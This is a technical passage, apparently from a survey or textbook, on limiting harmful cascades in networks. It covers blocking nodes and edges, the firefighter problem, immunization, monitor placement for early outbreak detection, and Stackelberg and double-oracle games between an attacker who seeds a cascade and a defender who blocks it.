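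D(B) = σ(S) − σ(S in the network without B),

where B is the set of removed nodes or edges. A removed node counts as saved if the cascade would have activated it.

### Why greedy blocking can fail

Suppose the harm starts at *a* in the running example. Under IC, removing either *b* or *c* alone saves 0.78125 nodes on average. Removing both saves 1.65625, more than the sum, because the defender has to cut both routes to *d* when both would carry the cascade, as with a correction that nobody passes on.

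The number of nodes saved is therefore not submodular. Suppose that every edge transmits with probability 1, that *d* is replaced with 1,000 copies, and that two separate two-node chains also lead away from *a*. Removing only *b* or only *c* saves one node, while removing the first node of a chain saves two. A greedy defender with two removals cuts both chains and saves four nodes, although removing *b* and *c* would have saved 1,003. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Influence Minimization via Node Blocking*, conclude that the greedy algorithm has no useful worst-case guarantee under IC.

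Greedy works much better under LT. Each node keeps at most one incoming live edge, so at most one live path leads to it from the seeds, and a set of blockers saves exactly those nodes whose paths it touches. The number of nodes saved is therefore submodular, and greedy saves at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, apart from estimation error. In *Optimizing the Structure of Diffusion Networks*, Khalil (2014), working with Dilkina and Song, proved submodularity for changes to both nodes and edges and used it to build algorithms that take time proportional to the size of the network.

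| Removed | Nodes saved, IC | Nodes saved, LT |
|---|---|---|
| *b* (or *c*) | 0.78125 | 0.875 |
| *d* | 0.65625 | 0.75 |
| *b* and *c* | 1.65625 | 1.75 |
| *b* and *d* | 1.15625 | 1.25 |

Under LT, the savings from *b* and *c* add up, because no live-edge graph contains both routes to *d*. The savings from *b* and *d* overlap in both models, because the two nodes lie on the same route.

The LT result assumes that the remaining weights stay the same after a removal. If removing *b* raised the weight of *c* on *d* from 1/2 to 1, that removal would save only 0.5 nodes. Removing both *b* and *c* would still save 1.75, so the diminishing returns would disappear.

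### How hard the problem is

Finding the best nodes or edges to remove is NP-hard under both models. Xie, Zhang and colleagues prove this for nodes under IC in *Minimizing the Influence of Misinformation via Vertex Blocking* (2023), by reduction from the densest k-subgraph problem, which is to find the k nodes of an undirected network with the most links among them. They build a new network in which a harmful seed has an edge to a node for each original node, and each of these has an edge to a node for every link that the original node belongs to. Every edge transmits with probability 1. A link's node escapes only if the defender blocks the nodes for both ends of the link, so blocking k nodes saves those k plus one for every link among them.

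An algorithm that guaranteed a constant fraction of the best savings would therefore guarantee a constant fraction for densest k-subgraph as well. The conjecture about hidden dense clusters that Charikar and colleagues used for target sets would rule this out. Xie and colleagues also state that getting arbitrarily close to the smallest remaining spread is NP-hard. In a longer version, *Influence Minimization via Blocking Strategies*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add the condition that the smallest remaining spread is a fixed fraction of the network they construct.

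### Estimating the effect of every removal at once

Early algorithms used greedy selection. In *Minimizing the Spread of Contamination by Blocking Links in a Network*, Kimura, Saito and Motoda (2008) blocked edges greedily on large real networks and did significantly better than conventional rules for removing links. They also found that removing nodes with many outgoing edges is often effective, but blocking the edges between such nodes is not necessarily so. A likely reason is that the cascade has many other routes between well-connected nodes.

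Simulating each possible removal separately takes far too long. Choosing ten nodes in a network of 7,115, with 10,000 simulations per candidate, requires about 710 million simulated cascades. Xie and colleagues reduce this to 100,000 live-edge graphs by computing the effect of every removal in a graph at once.

Their method uses dominator trees, which come from the analysis of computer programs. In a live-edge graph with one seed, node u dominates node v if every live path from the seed to v passes through u. Removing u then saves v. Each active node other than the seed has a closest dominator, and linking every node to its closest dominator produces a tree with the seed at the root. The nodes that u saves are u itself and everything below it in the tree. The algorithm repeats three steps:

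1. Draw a live-edge graph and build its dominator tree, which takes almost linear time.
2. Count the nodes in the subtree below each node, including the node itself.
3. Average these counts over many live-edge graphs to estimate how many nodes each removal saves.

In the running example, suppose every edge is live and the seed is *a*. Nodes *b*, *c* and *d* are all children of *a* in the dominator tree, because neither *b* nor *c* lies on every path from *a* to *d*. Node *e* is a child of *d*. Removing *b* saves one node, and removing *d* saves two. If *c*→*d* is not live, *d* becomes a child of *b*, and removing *b* saves three. Averaged over all 64 live-edge graphs, removing *b* saves 0.78125 nodes. Several seeds can be merged into one before the process starts. To evaluate edge removal, the algorithm places an artificial node in the middle of each edge and leaves these nodes out of the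 count.

The trees show only how much blocking each node alone would save, so the algorithm must sample new graphs after every choice. It makes the same choices as the older greedy method, apart from sampling error, and can also miss pairs such as *b* and *c*. GreedyReplace, a second algorithm by Xie and colleagues, is meant to correct this. It first blocks the best of the seeds' out-neighbours, then goes back through them in reverse order, replacing each one if blocking another node would save more. In an example with nine nodes and two removals, it blocks both of the seed's out-neighbours and stops the cascade completely, while ordinary greedy leaves one of them active.

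Xie and colleagues tested their algorithms on eight networks with 1,005 to 1.13 million nodes. With a budget of ten nodes, the simulation-based greedy method did not finish within 24 hours on six of the networks in one of the two settings for edge probabilities. The new algorithms were at least 1,000 times faster. The table shows the average spread that remained in that setting, where each edge was randomly assigned a probability of 10%, 1% or 0.1%. The spread includes the ten random seeds, so a value of 10 means that nothing spread beyond them.

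| Network | Nodes | Blocked | Random | Highest out-degree | Greedy | GreedyReplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-Vote | 7,115 | 20 | 512.6 | 325.5 | 131.3 | 130.8 |
| Wiki-Vote | 7,115 | 100 | 496.1 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 14.5 |
| EmailAll | 265,214 | 20 | 549.0 | 286.0 | 14.6 | 13.6 |
| EmailAll | 265,214 | 100 | 544.6 | 55.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Twitter | 81,306 | 20 | 16,801 | 16,610 | 16,101 | 16,100 |
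| Twitter | 81,306 | 100 | 16,771 | 16,057 | 13,619 | 13,181 |

Blocking 20 well-chosen nodes out of 265,214 almost stopped the cascade in the EmailAll network, while blocking 20 random ones probably had almost no effect. On Twitter, where the cascade reached a fifth of all users, blocking 100 accounts still left a spread of more than 13,000. GreedyReplace did only slightly better than greedy in most cases, so the structures that make greedy perform badly in theory may be uncommon in such networks. On pieces of a real network small enough to search exhaustively, GreedyReplace left a spread within 0.12% of the minimum after four removals. Ten of the roughly 12 active nodes were seeds, which makes this gap look smaller, but it is still under 1% when the seeds are excluded.

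Removing an edge usually achieves less than removing a node. In the smallest network, an email network of 1,005 people, blocking 100 edges left a spread of 189.5, while blocking 100 nodes left 13.5.

### Guarantees for a particular network

Wang and colleagues apply sandwich approximation to blocking. Their lower bound counts a node as saved only if a single blocker would be enough to save it, and their upper bound counts it if any blocker lies on a live route to it. Both bounds are submodular. Removing *b* and *c* in the running example gives a lower bound of 1.5625 and an upper bound equal to the true value of 1.65625. If only *b* is removed, the lower bound is exact and the upper bound is 0.875. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how many nodes can be reached by parallel routes.

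Chen and Wang (2026) use the same lower bound in a faster algorithm, SIG, in *Efficient Influence Minimization via Source-Integrated Sampling*. SIG samples the edges among ordinary nodes but computes the effect of the edges that leave the seeds exactly, so each sample gives more information. Much like OPIM-C, it then compares a lower bound on what its blockers save with an upper bound on what any k blockers could save, and doubles the number of samples if the two are too far apart.

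In every experiment, SIG certified, with a small probability of error, that its blockers saved at least 60% as many nodes as the best possible blockers would. If the conjecture about dense clusters is true, hardness results rule out a guarantee of this kind that holds on every network, but a defender only needs one for the network being protected.

Chen and Wang also simulated a cascade among 1.13 million YouTube users. Its ten seeds came from the 200 users with the most outgoing edges, and each edge's probability was one divided by the number of edges into its target. Blocking 100 users cut the estimated number of other people reached from about 80,900 to 45,100. SIG took 2.3 seconds, while the fastest earlier method that finished took more than 22 minutes. Xie and colleagues had used the same network with random seeds and lower probabilities, and their cascade reached only about five people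 besides the seeds. The effect of a given number of removals therefore depends heavily on where the cascade starts and how easily it spreads.

### Placing defences as the cascade advances

A defender may be able to protect only a few nodes at a time while a cascade is spreading. Hartnell introduced a simple version of this situation, the firefighter problem, in 1995. A fire starts at one node. At each step the defender permanently protects one node that is not burning, and the fire then spreads to every unprotected neighbour of a burning node.

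In the running example with a fire at *a*, the defender can protect *b*, let the fire take *c*, and then protect *d*. This saves *b*, *d* and *e*. Removing a single node in advance saves at most two nodes, and removing both *b* and *c* in advance saves four. A defender who can act repeatedly has more resources in total, but the fire reaches some of the best positions before the defender can protect them.

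On a tree, protecting a node saves everything below it. Hartnell and Li showed that a greedy defender, who always protects the node that saves the most, saves at least half as many nodes as the best strategy. The proof compares the two strategies step by step. The node that the best strategy protects at step i cannot be burning yet under greedy, because the fire has not had time to reach it. Greedy could have chosen that node, so protecting it would have saved at most as many additional nodes as greedy's own choice did. Summed over all steps, the nodes that only the best strategy saves are at most as many as the nodes greedy saves, so the best strategy saves at most twice as many as greedy.

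Finding the best strategy is NP-hard even on trees in which no node has more than three neighbours. Later algorithms for trees raised the guaranteed fraction of the optimum from one half to 1 − 1/e, and in 2017 Adjiashvili, Baggio and Zenklusen showed how to get arbitrarily close to the optimum in polynomial time. This is possible because trees have only one path between any two nodes. On general networks with n nodes, Anshelevich and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee saving even a 1/n^(1−ε) fraction of the most nodes that could be saved. They also studied a version in which protection spreads from node to node like the fire. In that version, the number of nodes saved has diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm again has a constant-factor guarantee, much as it does for a sufficiently contagious counter-cascade.

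Whether a defender can contain a fire can also depend on how many nodes they can protect per step. On an infinite square grid, protecting two nodes per step is enough to contain a fire that starts at a single node, but protecting one is not.

### Protecting nodes before the seeds are known

Vaccination and routine security work take place before anyone knows where the harm will start, so the defender can minimize the average spread over all likely seeds. If each node of the running example is equally likely to be the seed under IC, and a protected node cannot be the seed, the best single node to protect is *d*, which saves 0.61 nodes on average, compared with 0.42 for *b*. When *a* is known to be the seed, *b* is a better choice than *d*.

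In networks with hubs, protecting nodes at random is very inefficient. For example, in a large random network, 1% of the nodes might have 1,000 neighbours and the rest ten, with each edge transmitting with probability 1%. About half of all edges then lead to a hub, so a newly active node has about 507 further neighbours on average and activates about five of them. The cascade dies out only if this number falls below one, which requires protecting about 80% of the nodes if they are chosen at random. Protecting only the hubs, 1% of the network, lowers the number to about 0.04.

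A defender who cannot tell which nodes are hubs can use acquaintance immunization, which Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed in 2003. The defender picks nodes at random, then picks a random neighbour of each and protects those neighbours. In this example, about half of the chosen neighbours are hubs, and protecting about 2.5% of the network is enough. An attacker who doesn't know the network's structure can find hubs in a similar way.

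Degree does not always identify the right nodes, however, as the earlier example of a bridge with only two links shows.

Another approach uses the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge links i to j, and a 0 otherwise. Suppose the network is undirected and every edge has probability p. A node becomes active at step t only if a walk of t live edges leads to it from a seed, so the expected number of newly active nodes at step t is at most pᵗ times the number of walks of that length. In the long run, the number of walks grows at most by a factor of λ₁ per step, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of A. If pλ₁ is below 1, the bound shrinks and the cascade stays limited. Summing over all steps gives, for any k seeds,

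σ(S) ≤ √(nk) / (1 − pλ₁).

With a million nodes, ten seeds and pλ₁ = 0.9, the spread is at most about 31,600 nodes. If the defender lowers pλ₁ to 0.5, the limit falls to about 6,300, whichever seeds the attacker chooses. The eigenvalue λ₁ also sets the epidemic threshold for infections that nodes can recover from and catch again. Standard approximations predict that such an infection dies out if the ratio of the infection rate to the recovery rate is below 1/λ₁.

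A star with 10,000 outer nodes has λ₁ = 100, and protecting its hub reduces this to 0. A group of 100 nodes all linked to one another has λ₁ = 99, but removing one node lowers it only to 98. Removing the edge between i and j lowers λ₁ by at most 2uᵢuⱼ, where u is the unit eigenvector for λ₁, so the edges with the largest products are natural candidates for removal. *Eigen-Optimization on Large Graphs by Edge Manipulation* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2016) presents algorithms for choosing edges to delete in large networks.

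The eigenvalue describes long-run growth and is little help in predicting short cascades or cascades from a particular starting point. The running example has no directed cycles, so its largest eigenvalue is 0 before and after any removal, even though removing *b* limits a cascade from *a*.

### What removal costs, and when hardening is better

The standard objective counts a removed node as saved, which makes sense for a vaccinated person but not for a computer that the defender switches off. Without any defence, an average of 3.34 of the six nodes in the running example stay inactive in a cascade from *a*. Switching off *b* leaves an average of only 3.125 nodes both inactive and still working, fewer than with no defence. Cutting the edge *a*→*b* instead leaves 4.125.

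Removal also breaks useful connections. The running example has ten pairs of nodes in which the first can reach the second. The table shows how many of these pairs survive each defence when the harm starts at *a* under IC.

| Defence | Nodes saved | Pairs still connected |
|---|---|---|
| Remove *d* | 0.66 | 3 |
| Remove *b* | 0.78 | 7 |
| Cut *a*→*b* | 0.78 | 9 |
| Remove *b* and *c* | 1.66 | 2 |
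| Cut *a*→*b* and *a*→*c* | 1.66 | 6 |
| Halve the probability of *a*→*b* | 0.39 | 10 |

Cutting edges looks much better here, but only because the defender knows where the harm starts. If it started at *b*, cutting *a*→*b* would not reduce the spread. *Influence Minimization Under Budget and Matroid Constraints* (2019) also favours removing a few edges, to limit bad actors while disturbing the rest of the network as little as possible.

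Hardening keeps every connection but gives weaker protection. If it makes a node immune with probability h, hardening one node saves, on average, h times as many nodes as removing it. Whether it is better to remove one node or harden two depends on how the nodes are connected. Giving *b* and *c* each an independent 50% chance of immunity saves 0.80 nodes on average, slightly more than removing one of them, because they lie on parallel routes. Doing the same for *b* and *d* saves only 0.65 because they lie on the same route, so removing *b* is better.

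Hardening that only lowers each activation attempt's chance of success does little for a hub that faces many attempts. If 100 active neighbours each have a 10% chance of activating the hub, halving that chance still leaves it with a 99.4% probability of becoming active. The same measure can work well when applied to the whole network, because halving every edge probability also halves pλ₁. Lowering pλ₁ from 1.5 to 0.75, for example, prevents large cascades from a few seeds without removing any nodes.

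## Placing monitors to detect a cascade early

A defender who does not know where a cascade will start can place monitors at up to k nodes and respond when one raises an alarm. A monitor at node v raises the alarm as soon as v becomes active. The defender wants to choose nodes that minimize the harm a cascade starting anywhere does before the first alarm.

### What to optimize

Krause, Leskovec and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks*, start from a list of scenarios, each with a probability. Under IC, a scenario i consists of a source and a live-edge graph, which together fix the step at which each node becomes active. The monitors in a set A detect the cascade at T(A, i), the earliest step at which any of them becomes active, or never. Let πᵢ(t) be the harm if detection comes at step t, where later detection never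 means less harm. The harm averted is then

Rᵢ(A) = πᵢ(∞) − πᵢ(T(A, i)),

and the objective R(A) is the average of Rᵢ(A) over all scenarios. Different choices of π give the three usual objectives: the probability of detection, the time to detection, and the number of nodes affected before detection. The third assumes that an alarm stops the cascade everywhere at once.

The table compares them for a single monitor in the running example under IC, assuming the cascade is equally likely to start at any of the six nodes. An undetected cascade counts as taking four steps to detect.

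| Monitor | Cascades detected | Average steps to detection | Nodes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 17% | 3.33 | 0.28 |
| *b* or *c* | 25% | 3.08 | 0.20 |
| *d* | 41% | 2.69 | 0.20 |
| *e* | 45% | 2.63 | 0 |
| *f* | 17% | 3.33 | 0.08 |

Node *e* is the best place for a monitor by the first two measures, because every other node can reach it. But it is always the last node to become active, so a monitor there saves no nodes. A monitor at *a* detects only cascades that start at *a*, yet it saves the most nodes, about 40% of those that would otherwise become active after the source.

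The first objective is equivalent to influence maximization with every edge reversed. A monitor at v detects a cascade exactly when a live path leads from the source to v, and with the edges reversed, v would reach that source as a seed. The defender can therefore simulate many cascades from random sources and pick the k nodes that together detect the most. Spaeh and colleagues mention early outbreak detection as one use for their algorithms with a step limit. Run on recorded cascades with the edges reversed, these algorithms could look for monitors within, say, three steps of as many potential sources as possible.

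### Why greedy works for monitors

In any one scenario, only the earliest alarm matters, so Rᵢ(A) is the largest value of Rᵢ for any single monitor in A. Adding a monitor s to A therefore raises Rᵢ by

max(0, Rᵢ({s}) − Rᵢ(A)).

If B contains A, then Rᵢ(B) is at least Rᵢ(A), so adding monitor s to B gains no more than adding it to A. Rᵢ is therefore submodular in every scenario, and so is the average over scenarios. This means that greedy placement of k monitors averts at least 1 − 1/e of the most harm that any k monitors could avert. In the running example, it picks *a* and then *d*, which together save 0.44 nodes on average, the most any pair can save.

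The proof uses only the times at which nodes become active, so it holds however the cascade spreads, even with fixed thresholds, where greedy seed selection has no useful guarantee. Greedy blocking can fail under IC because the defender may have to cut two routes at once, whereas one alarm is enough to trigger a response on every route.

This advantage depends on the response covering the whole network. If a monitor could only stop its own node from passing the cascade on, the defender would again have to cover parallel routes, such as those through *b* and *c*, and diminishing returns would not hold, as with blocking.

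The guarantee also applies only to the harm averted. If the best placement averts 99% of the harm, greedy might avert only 63% and leave 37 times as much. Krause and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within any factor of the smallest remaining harm. They reduce from set cover, with one scenario for each item and one possible monitor for each subset. A placement of k monitors can detect every scenario exactly when k subsets cover every item, and an algorithm with such a guarantee would have to find that placement whenever it exists, because any multiple of zero is zero.

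### Monitors with different costs

Some locations cost more to monitor than others, so the defender may have a total budget instead of a fixed number of monitors. Greedy selection that ignores cost can then waste the budget. With a budget of 100, it would choose one monitor that costs 100 and saves ten nodes instead of 100 monitors that cost 1 each and save nine different nodes each.

Dividing each monitor's gain by its cost fixes this case but fails in others. A monitor that costs 1 and saves 2 nodes has a better ratio than one that costs 100 and saves 100, but after buying the first, the defender can no longer afford the second.

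In *Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks* (2007), Leskovec and colleagues run both versions and keep the better result, which guarantees at least half of 1 − 1/e, or about 32%, of the optimum. A more thorough method raises the guarantee to 63% by trying every starting set of three monitors and extending each one by the ratio rule. This is impractical for large networks, since a network of 12,527 nodes has more than 300 billion such sets.

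### Tests on water networks and blogs

Leskovec and colleagues tested their approach on two kinds of cascade, contamination in drinking water and news stories on blogs. The water data came from the Battle of the Water Sensor Networks, a 2006 challenge to place sensors in two networks, one with 129 nodes and the other with 12,527. The larger network had 3.6 million scenarios, which differed in where and when a contaminant entered.

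Krause and colleagues simulated all of these scenarios, which took 20 desktop computers about nine days. The full results would have filled 47 terabytes, but the algorithm needs only the detection time for each location in each scenario and the harm at each time. Most contaminations also reach few locations, so 16 gigabytes were enough.

The choice of objective made a large difference when they placed 20 monitors in the larger network:

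| Objective | Contaminations detected | Reduction in people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 45% | 50% |
| People affected | 34% | 83% |
| A compromise between the two | 42% | 78% |

Most contaminations stayed local, but a few spread through much of the network. Catching those few early protects many people but hardly raises the share of contaminations detected. A small random sample of scenarios would probably miss them, so Krause and colleagues simulated every scenario.

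Placing monitors at the nodes with the most pipes, the largest population, the highest flow or the widest pipes was not significantly better than placing them at random. In a real city network of about 21,000 nodes, five monitors chosen by the greedy algorithm did as well as 21 placed at random. The challenge's organizers compared 15 entries in 30 settings. The greedy placements were unbeaten in 26 settings, meaning that no other entry did at least as well on every objective and better on one. The next best entry was unbeaten in 21.

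Greedy's results were also much closer to optimal than the general guarantee of 63%. As with seeds, adding the k largest remaining gains to the value of any placement, however it was found, gives an upper bound on what k monitors could achieve. For 20 monitors in the larger challenge network, this bound showed that greedy achieved at least 95% of the optimum for the amount of contaminated water consumed and at least 80% for detection time. For 30 monitors in the city network, with all objectives weighted equally, greedy achieved at least 91% of the optimum.

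Such bounds can also be calculated for the harm that remains in a particular network, even though no general guarantee exists. In the small network, ten greedy monitors reduced the average number of people affected from 899.7 to 91.3. A tighter bound from integer programming showed that even the best ten monitors would leave at least 73.8 people affected.

For blogs, the monitors are the blogs that someone reads to learn of big stories early. The data covered 45,000 blogs and 10.5 million posts from 2006, with 17,589 sizeable cascades of linked posts. A blog scored well if many other posts on a story appeared after its own. Ranking blogs by number of links, the best of the simple rankings, did about 45% worse than the greedy algorithm.

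When the limit was on the number of blogs, the greedy algorithm chose large ones with thousands of posts a year. Limiting the number of posts to read led it to choose small blogs that summarized what others were writing. These gave a reader the same score from 1,500 posts instead of 10,710, but they joined each story about three days later.

### An adversary who sees the monitors

An attacker who knows where the monitors are can start the cascade where the monitors help least. The defender should then maximize the harm averted in the worst scenario, the minimum of Rᵢ(A) over all i, instead of the average.

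This minimum is not submodular. Suppose a cascade starts at the head of one of two chains of 1,000 nodes, both of which lead into the same final chain of three nodes, and every edge always transmits. The defender has two monitors. A monitor at the head of one long chain saves 1,002 nodes if the cascade starts there but none if it starts at the other head, so its worst case is zero. A monitor at the first of the three shared nodes always saves two nodes, so the greedy algorithm picks it first. No second monitor can then improve the worst case, so greedy saves only two nodes, whereas monitors at both heads would save 1,002. Lengthening the two chains makes this gap arbitrarily large.

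No other fast algorithm can avoid the problem with the same number of monitors. Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives*, prove that guaranteeing any positive fraction of the best worst case is NP-hard, however small the fraction. Their own algorithm, SATURATE, therefore allows the defender up to αk monitors, for some α of at least 1. It searches for the highest level of protection c that it can achieve in every scenario:

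1. Choose c halfway between the highest level achieved so far and the lowest level ruled out.
2. In each scenario, count the harm averted only up to c, and average these capped values over all scenarios.
3. Add monitors greedily until the average equals c, which means that every scenario has reached c.
4. If this takes more than αk monitors, rule out c. Otherwise, record c as achieved. Then return to step 1.

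The capped average is submodular, so the greedy algorithm works well on it. The cap also makes greedy improve poorly protected scenarios instead of ones that are already well protected. In the two-chain example with c = 1,002, greedy picks both heads.

If the values Rᵢ are whole numbers, SATURATE does at least as well in the worst case as the best k monitors when

α = 1 + ln(max Σ Rᵢ({s})), with the sum taken over all scenarios i and the maximum over all locations s.

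This guarantee may require many more monitors. If the defender cares only about detection and no location detects more than 100 scenarios, α is about 5.6, so matching the best ten monitors could take 56. Krause and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially smaller factor, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. In their experiments they set α = 1, which gives up the guarantee, and SATURATE still did well.

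They tested SATURATE on 3,424 contaminations that each reached at least 10% of the larger water network. When the aim was to minimize the longest detection time, greedy made no progress, because that time stays at the full 48 hours of the simulation until the monitors can detect every contamination, so all first monitors scored the same. With 25 monitors, SATURATE's longest detection time was 60% shorter than that of simulated annealing, a general search method that tries random swaps. When the aim was to minimize the largest number of people affected, greedy did reasonably well and simulated annealing sometimes beat SATURATE. Some contaminations affected far more people than others, so covering the largest ones improved the worst case step by step.

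Protecting against every possible source can be too expensive. The earlier water study found that detecting all 3.6 million scenarios would take more than 2,000 monitors, but 23 were enough to detect every scenario that affected at least 500 nodes. Placing monitors to maximize the average score left the worst-case score at zero, even with 50 monitors. Maximizing the worst-case score instead raised it to 60% of the maximum and lowered the average only slightly. An attacker could still start many smaller cascades that no monitor would detect.

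The attacker may also disable monitors. Krause, McMahan and colleagues, in *Sensor Placement for Outbreak Detection in Computer Security*, treat each combination of failed monitors as another scenario, so SATURATE still applies. The number of combinations grows quickly, and there are about 50 million ways to disable two nodes out of 10,000. For an attacker who disables monitors but does not choose the source, *Robust monotone submodular function maximization* (2018) gives the first algorithms that guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum, and they need no extra monitors. If the attacker can remove only one monitor, the fraction can be as close to 1 − 1/e as desired, though getting closer takes more computation.

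### What a late response can still save

So far, we have assumed that an alarm stops the cascade immediately. If the response takes r steps, the harm from detection at step t becomes πᵢ(t + r). Detecting a cascade later still never reduces the harm, so the greedy algorithm keeps its guarantee, but the best places for monitors may change.

In the running example, a monitor at *a* saves 0.28 nodes on average if the response is immediate. With a delay of one step, *b* and *c* may be active before the response, and the saving falls to 0.11. With a delay of two steps, only *e* can still be saved, and the saving falls to 0.04. A monitor at *d* saves 0.20 nodes with an immediate response but none with a delay of one step, because the only node after *d* is *e*. With that delay, the best pair therefore changes from *a* and *d* to *a* and either *b* or *c*, which saves 0.15 nodes.

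Faster responses may require the defender to act on weaker evidence, and none of the three objectives accounts for the harm caused by false alarms. That harm could be large if the response stops activity across the whole network. But with a delay of three steps, no placement in the running example saves any nodes, although a monitor at *e* still detects 45% of cascades.

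## Games between an attacker who seeds and a defender who blocks

Most blocking methods assume the defender knows the harmful seeds, or at least how likely each node is to be one. But an attacker who knows about the defences will choose seeds that get around them. The best defence then depends on who moves first and what each side can see.

### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose the defender can protect one node of the running example and the attacker can seed one, under IC. A protected node cannot become active, so seeding it gives a spread of zero. The table shows the spread for each combination.

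| Protected | Seed *a* | Seed *b* | Seed *c* | Seed *d* | Seed *e* | Seed *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| *b* | 1.88 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| *c* | 1.88 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| *d* | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| *e* | 2.44 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *f* | 2.66 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. If the attacker moves first and seeds *a*, it is too late to protect that node, and the defender's best response is to block *b* or *c*, which leaves a spread of 1.88 nodes. If the defender moves first, its best choice is to protect *a*, which holds the attacker to 1.75, because protecting *b* or *c* would let the attacker seed *a* and reach 1.88.

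The defender can do better still if the attacker sees only the probability of each choice. If the defender protects *a* half the time and *b* and *c* a quarter of the time each, seeding *a* activates 0.94 nodes on average, and seeding *b* or *c* activates 1.31. The attacker's best choice is *d* or *f*, which the defender never protects and which activates 1.5. The best probabilities therefore include some protection for *d* and *f*. With about 36% for *a*, 20% each for *b* and *c*, and 12% each for *d* and *f*, no seed activates more than 1.31 nodes on average. Hiding the actual choice thus reduces the damage by a quarter compared with the Stackelberg game.

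In a simultaneous game, neither side sees the other's choice before moving. If the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss, the game is zero-sum, and von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a defender who randomizes with the best probabilities loses nothing by revealing them. The simultaneous game therefore also has a value of 1.31.

### Finding the best odds with a double oracle

*Game-Theoretic Target Selection in Contagion-Based Domains* (Tsai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) studies a simultaneous game based on counterinsurgency. An insurgent group and its opponents each choose a few local leaders to win over, and those leaders influence others. The defender therefore starts a rival cascade instead of removing nodes. Both cascades follow IC with the same edge probabilities, and a coin flip settles ties. Randomizing is useful because the defender sends out teams repeatedly, and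 an enemy could ambush a team with predictable movements.

Let x_D be the probability that the defender chooses the set D, and let σ(A, D) be the expected number of nodes the attacker wins with the seed set A. The best odds solve a linear program:

minimize v, subject to Σ x_D · σ(A, D) ≤ v for every A, with the sum taken over all sets D.

This is easy for a table with six rows and six columns. With 1,000 nodes and 50 choices per side, however, each side has about 10⁸⁵ possible sets, and estimating σ for a single pair takes thousands of simulations. Tsai and colleagues therefore use a double oracle, which adds strategies one at a time:

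1. Start with a few defences and a few attacks.
2. Solve the linear program for these lists alone, which gives odds for both sides.
3. Search all possible defences for the best reply to the attacker's odds, and all possible attacks for the best reply to the defender's.
4. Add these replies to the lists and return to step 2, unless neither reply is an improvement.

When the process stops, the odds are optimal for the full game, because no choice outside the lists would help either side.

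If both lists for the running example contain only *a*, *b* and *c*, the linear program gives a value of 1.19. The attacker's search then finds that *d* and *f* are unprotected and worth 1.5 each. The value rises to 1.5 once the attacker can use them, then falls to 1.31 when the defender's search adds them to the defender's list. Node *e* never enters either list, because the attacker would achieve 1.48 with its current odds if the defender protected *e*, and seeding *e* would activate only one node.

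The searches in step 3 are hard problems. Tsai and colleagues prove that if the defender's search is approximate but the attacker's is exact, the final odds keep the approximation ratio of the defender's search, which is 1 − 1/e for greedy search. As with monitors, this ratio applies to the nodes saved, not to the losses, which can still be several times the optimum.

The table shows roughly how large a network each combination of search methods could handle in 20 minutes. The networks were artificial, with a few highly connected hubs. The "likely paths" method uses only the shortest and most probable routes around each node. PageRank scores nodes by their connections to other high-scoring nodes.

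| Defender's search | Attacker's search | Nodes | Choices per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Exhaustive | 15 | 3 |
| Greedy | Exhaustive | 20 | 3 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 100 | 3 |
| Likely paths | Likely paths | 450 | 20 |
| Likely paths | PageRank | 700 | 20 |
| PageRank | PageRank | over 1,000 | 20 |

Solving the full linear program directly worked only on networks of up to 11 or 12 nodes. On networks of up to 20 nodes, most of the faster methods did about as well as the exact ones, but defences based on PageRank did clearly worse. The PageRank defences did almost as well as the others on a model of the leadership network of an Afghan district, where most nodes belong to tightly linked village groups. On larger networks, Tsai and colleagues could test the defences only against a greedy attacker. A greedy attack is guaranteed to do only 63% as well as the best attack, so worst-case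 losses could be up to 58% higher than those measured.

### Planning for an attacker who sees the defence

An attacker can often see which accounts or machines a defender has removed. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Blocking Adversarial Influence in Social Networks*, therefore study the Stackelberg game in which the defender blocks a set D of up to k_D nodes and the attacker then seeds a set A of up to k_A others:

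min over D of max over A of σ(A in the network without D).

This is a bilevel program, an optimization problem with another one inside it, so evaluating even one defence requires solving an influence maximization problem. To make this manageable, Jia and colleagues replace σ with the number of seeds and their direct neighbours. This approximation loses some information, as in the running example, where the attacker's count is two nodes whether the defender protects *a*, *b* or *c*, although protecting *a* is better.

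Their exact method for this simplified problem keeps a growing list of attacks. It finds the defence that best withstands every attack on the list, adds the best attack against that defence, and repeats. They ran it on random networks of 15 to 65 nodes, with five blocked nodes and five seeds.

A faster version lets the attacker place fractions of a seed. The attacker's problem then becomes a linear program, and duality turns it from a maximization into a minimization, so the attacker's and defender's problems can be solved together as a single minimization. In tests on two real networks with 1,005 and 1,858 nodes, allowing fractions raised the attacker's result by less than 0.3%. The faster version gave results close to the exact method's in much less time.

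For larger networks, Jia and colleagues let the defender choose only among the nodes with the most neighbours. The table shows the results for a friendship network of 1,858 users in which the defender blocked 400 users, the attacker seeded 30, and each edge transmitted with probability 40%.

| Candidates for blocking | Seconds | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7.4 | 188.7 |
| 500 | 12.8 | 153.7 |
| 600 | 131 | 138.4 |
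| 639 | 589 | 133.1 |

With 400 candidates, the defender has to block them all, which is the same as choosing nodes by degree. That rule left a spread 42% larger than the best result in the table. But on artificial networks with a few strong hubs, rankings by centrality did about as well as the bilevel program.

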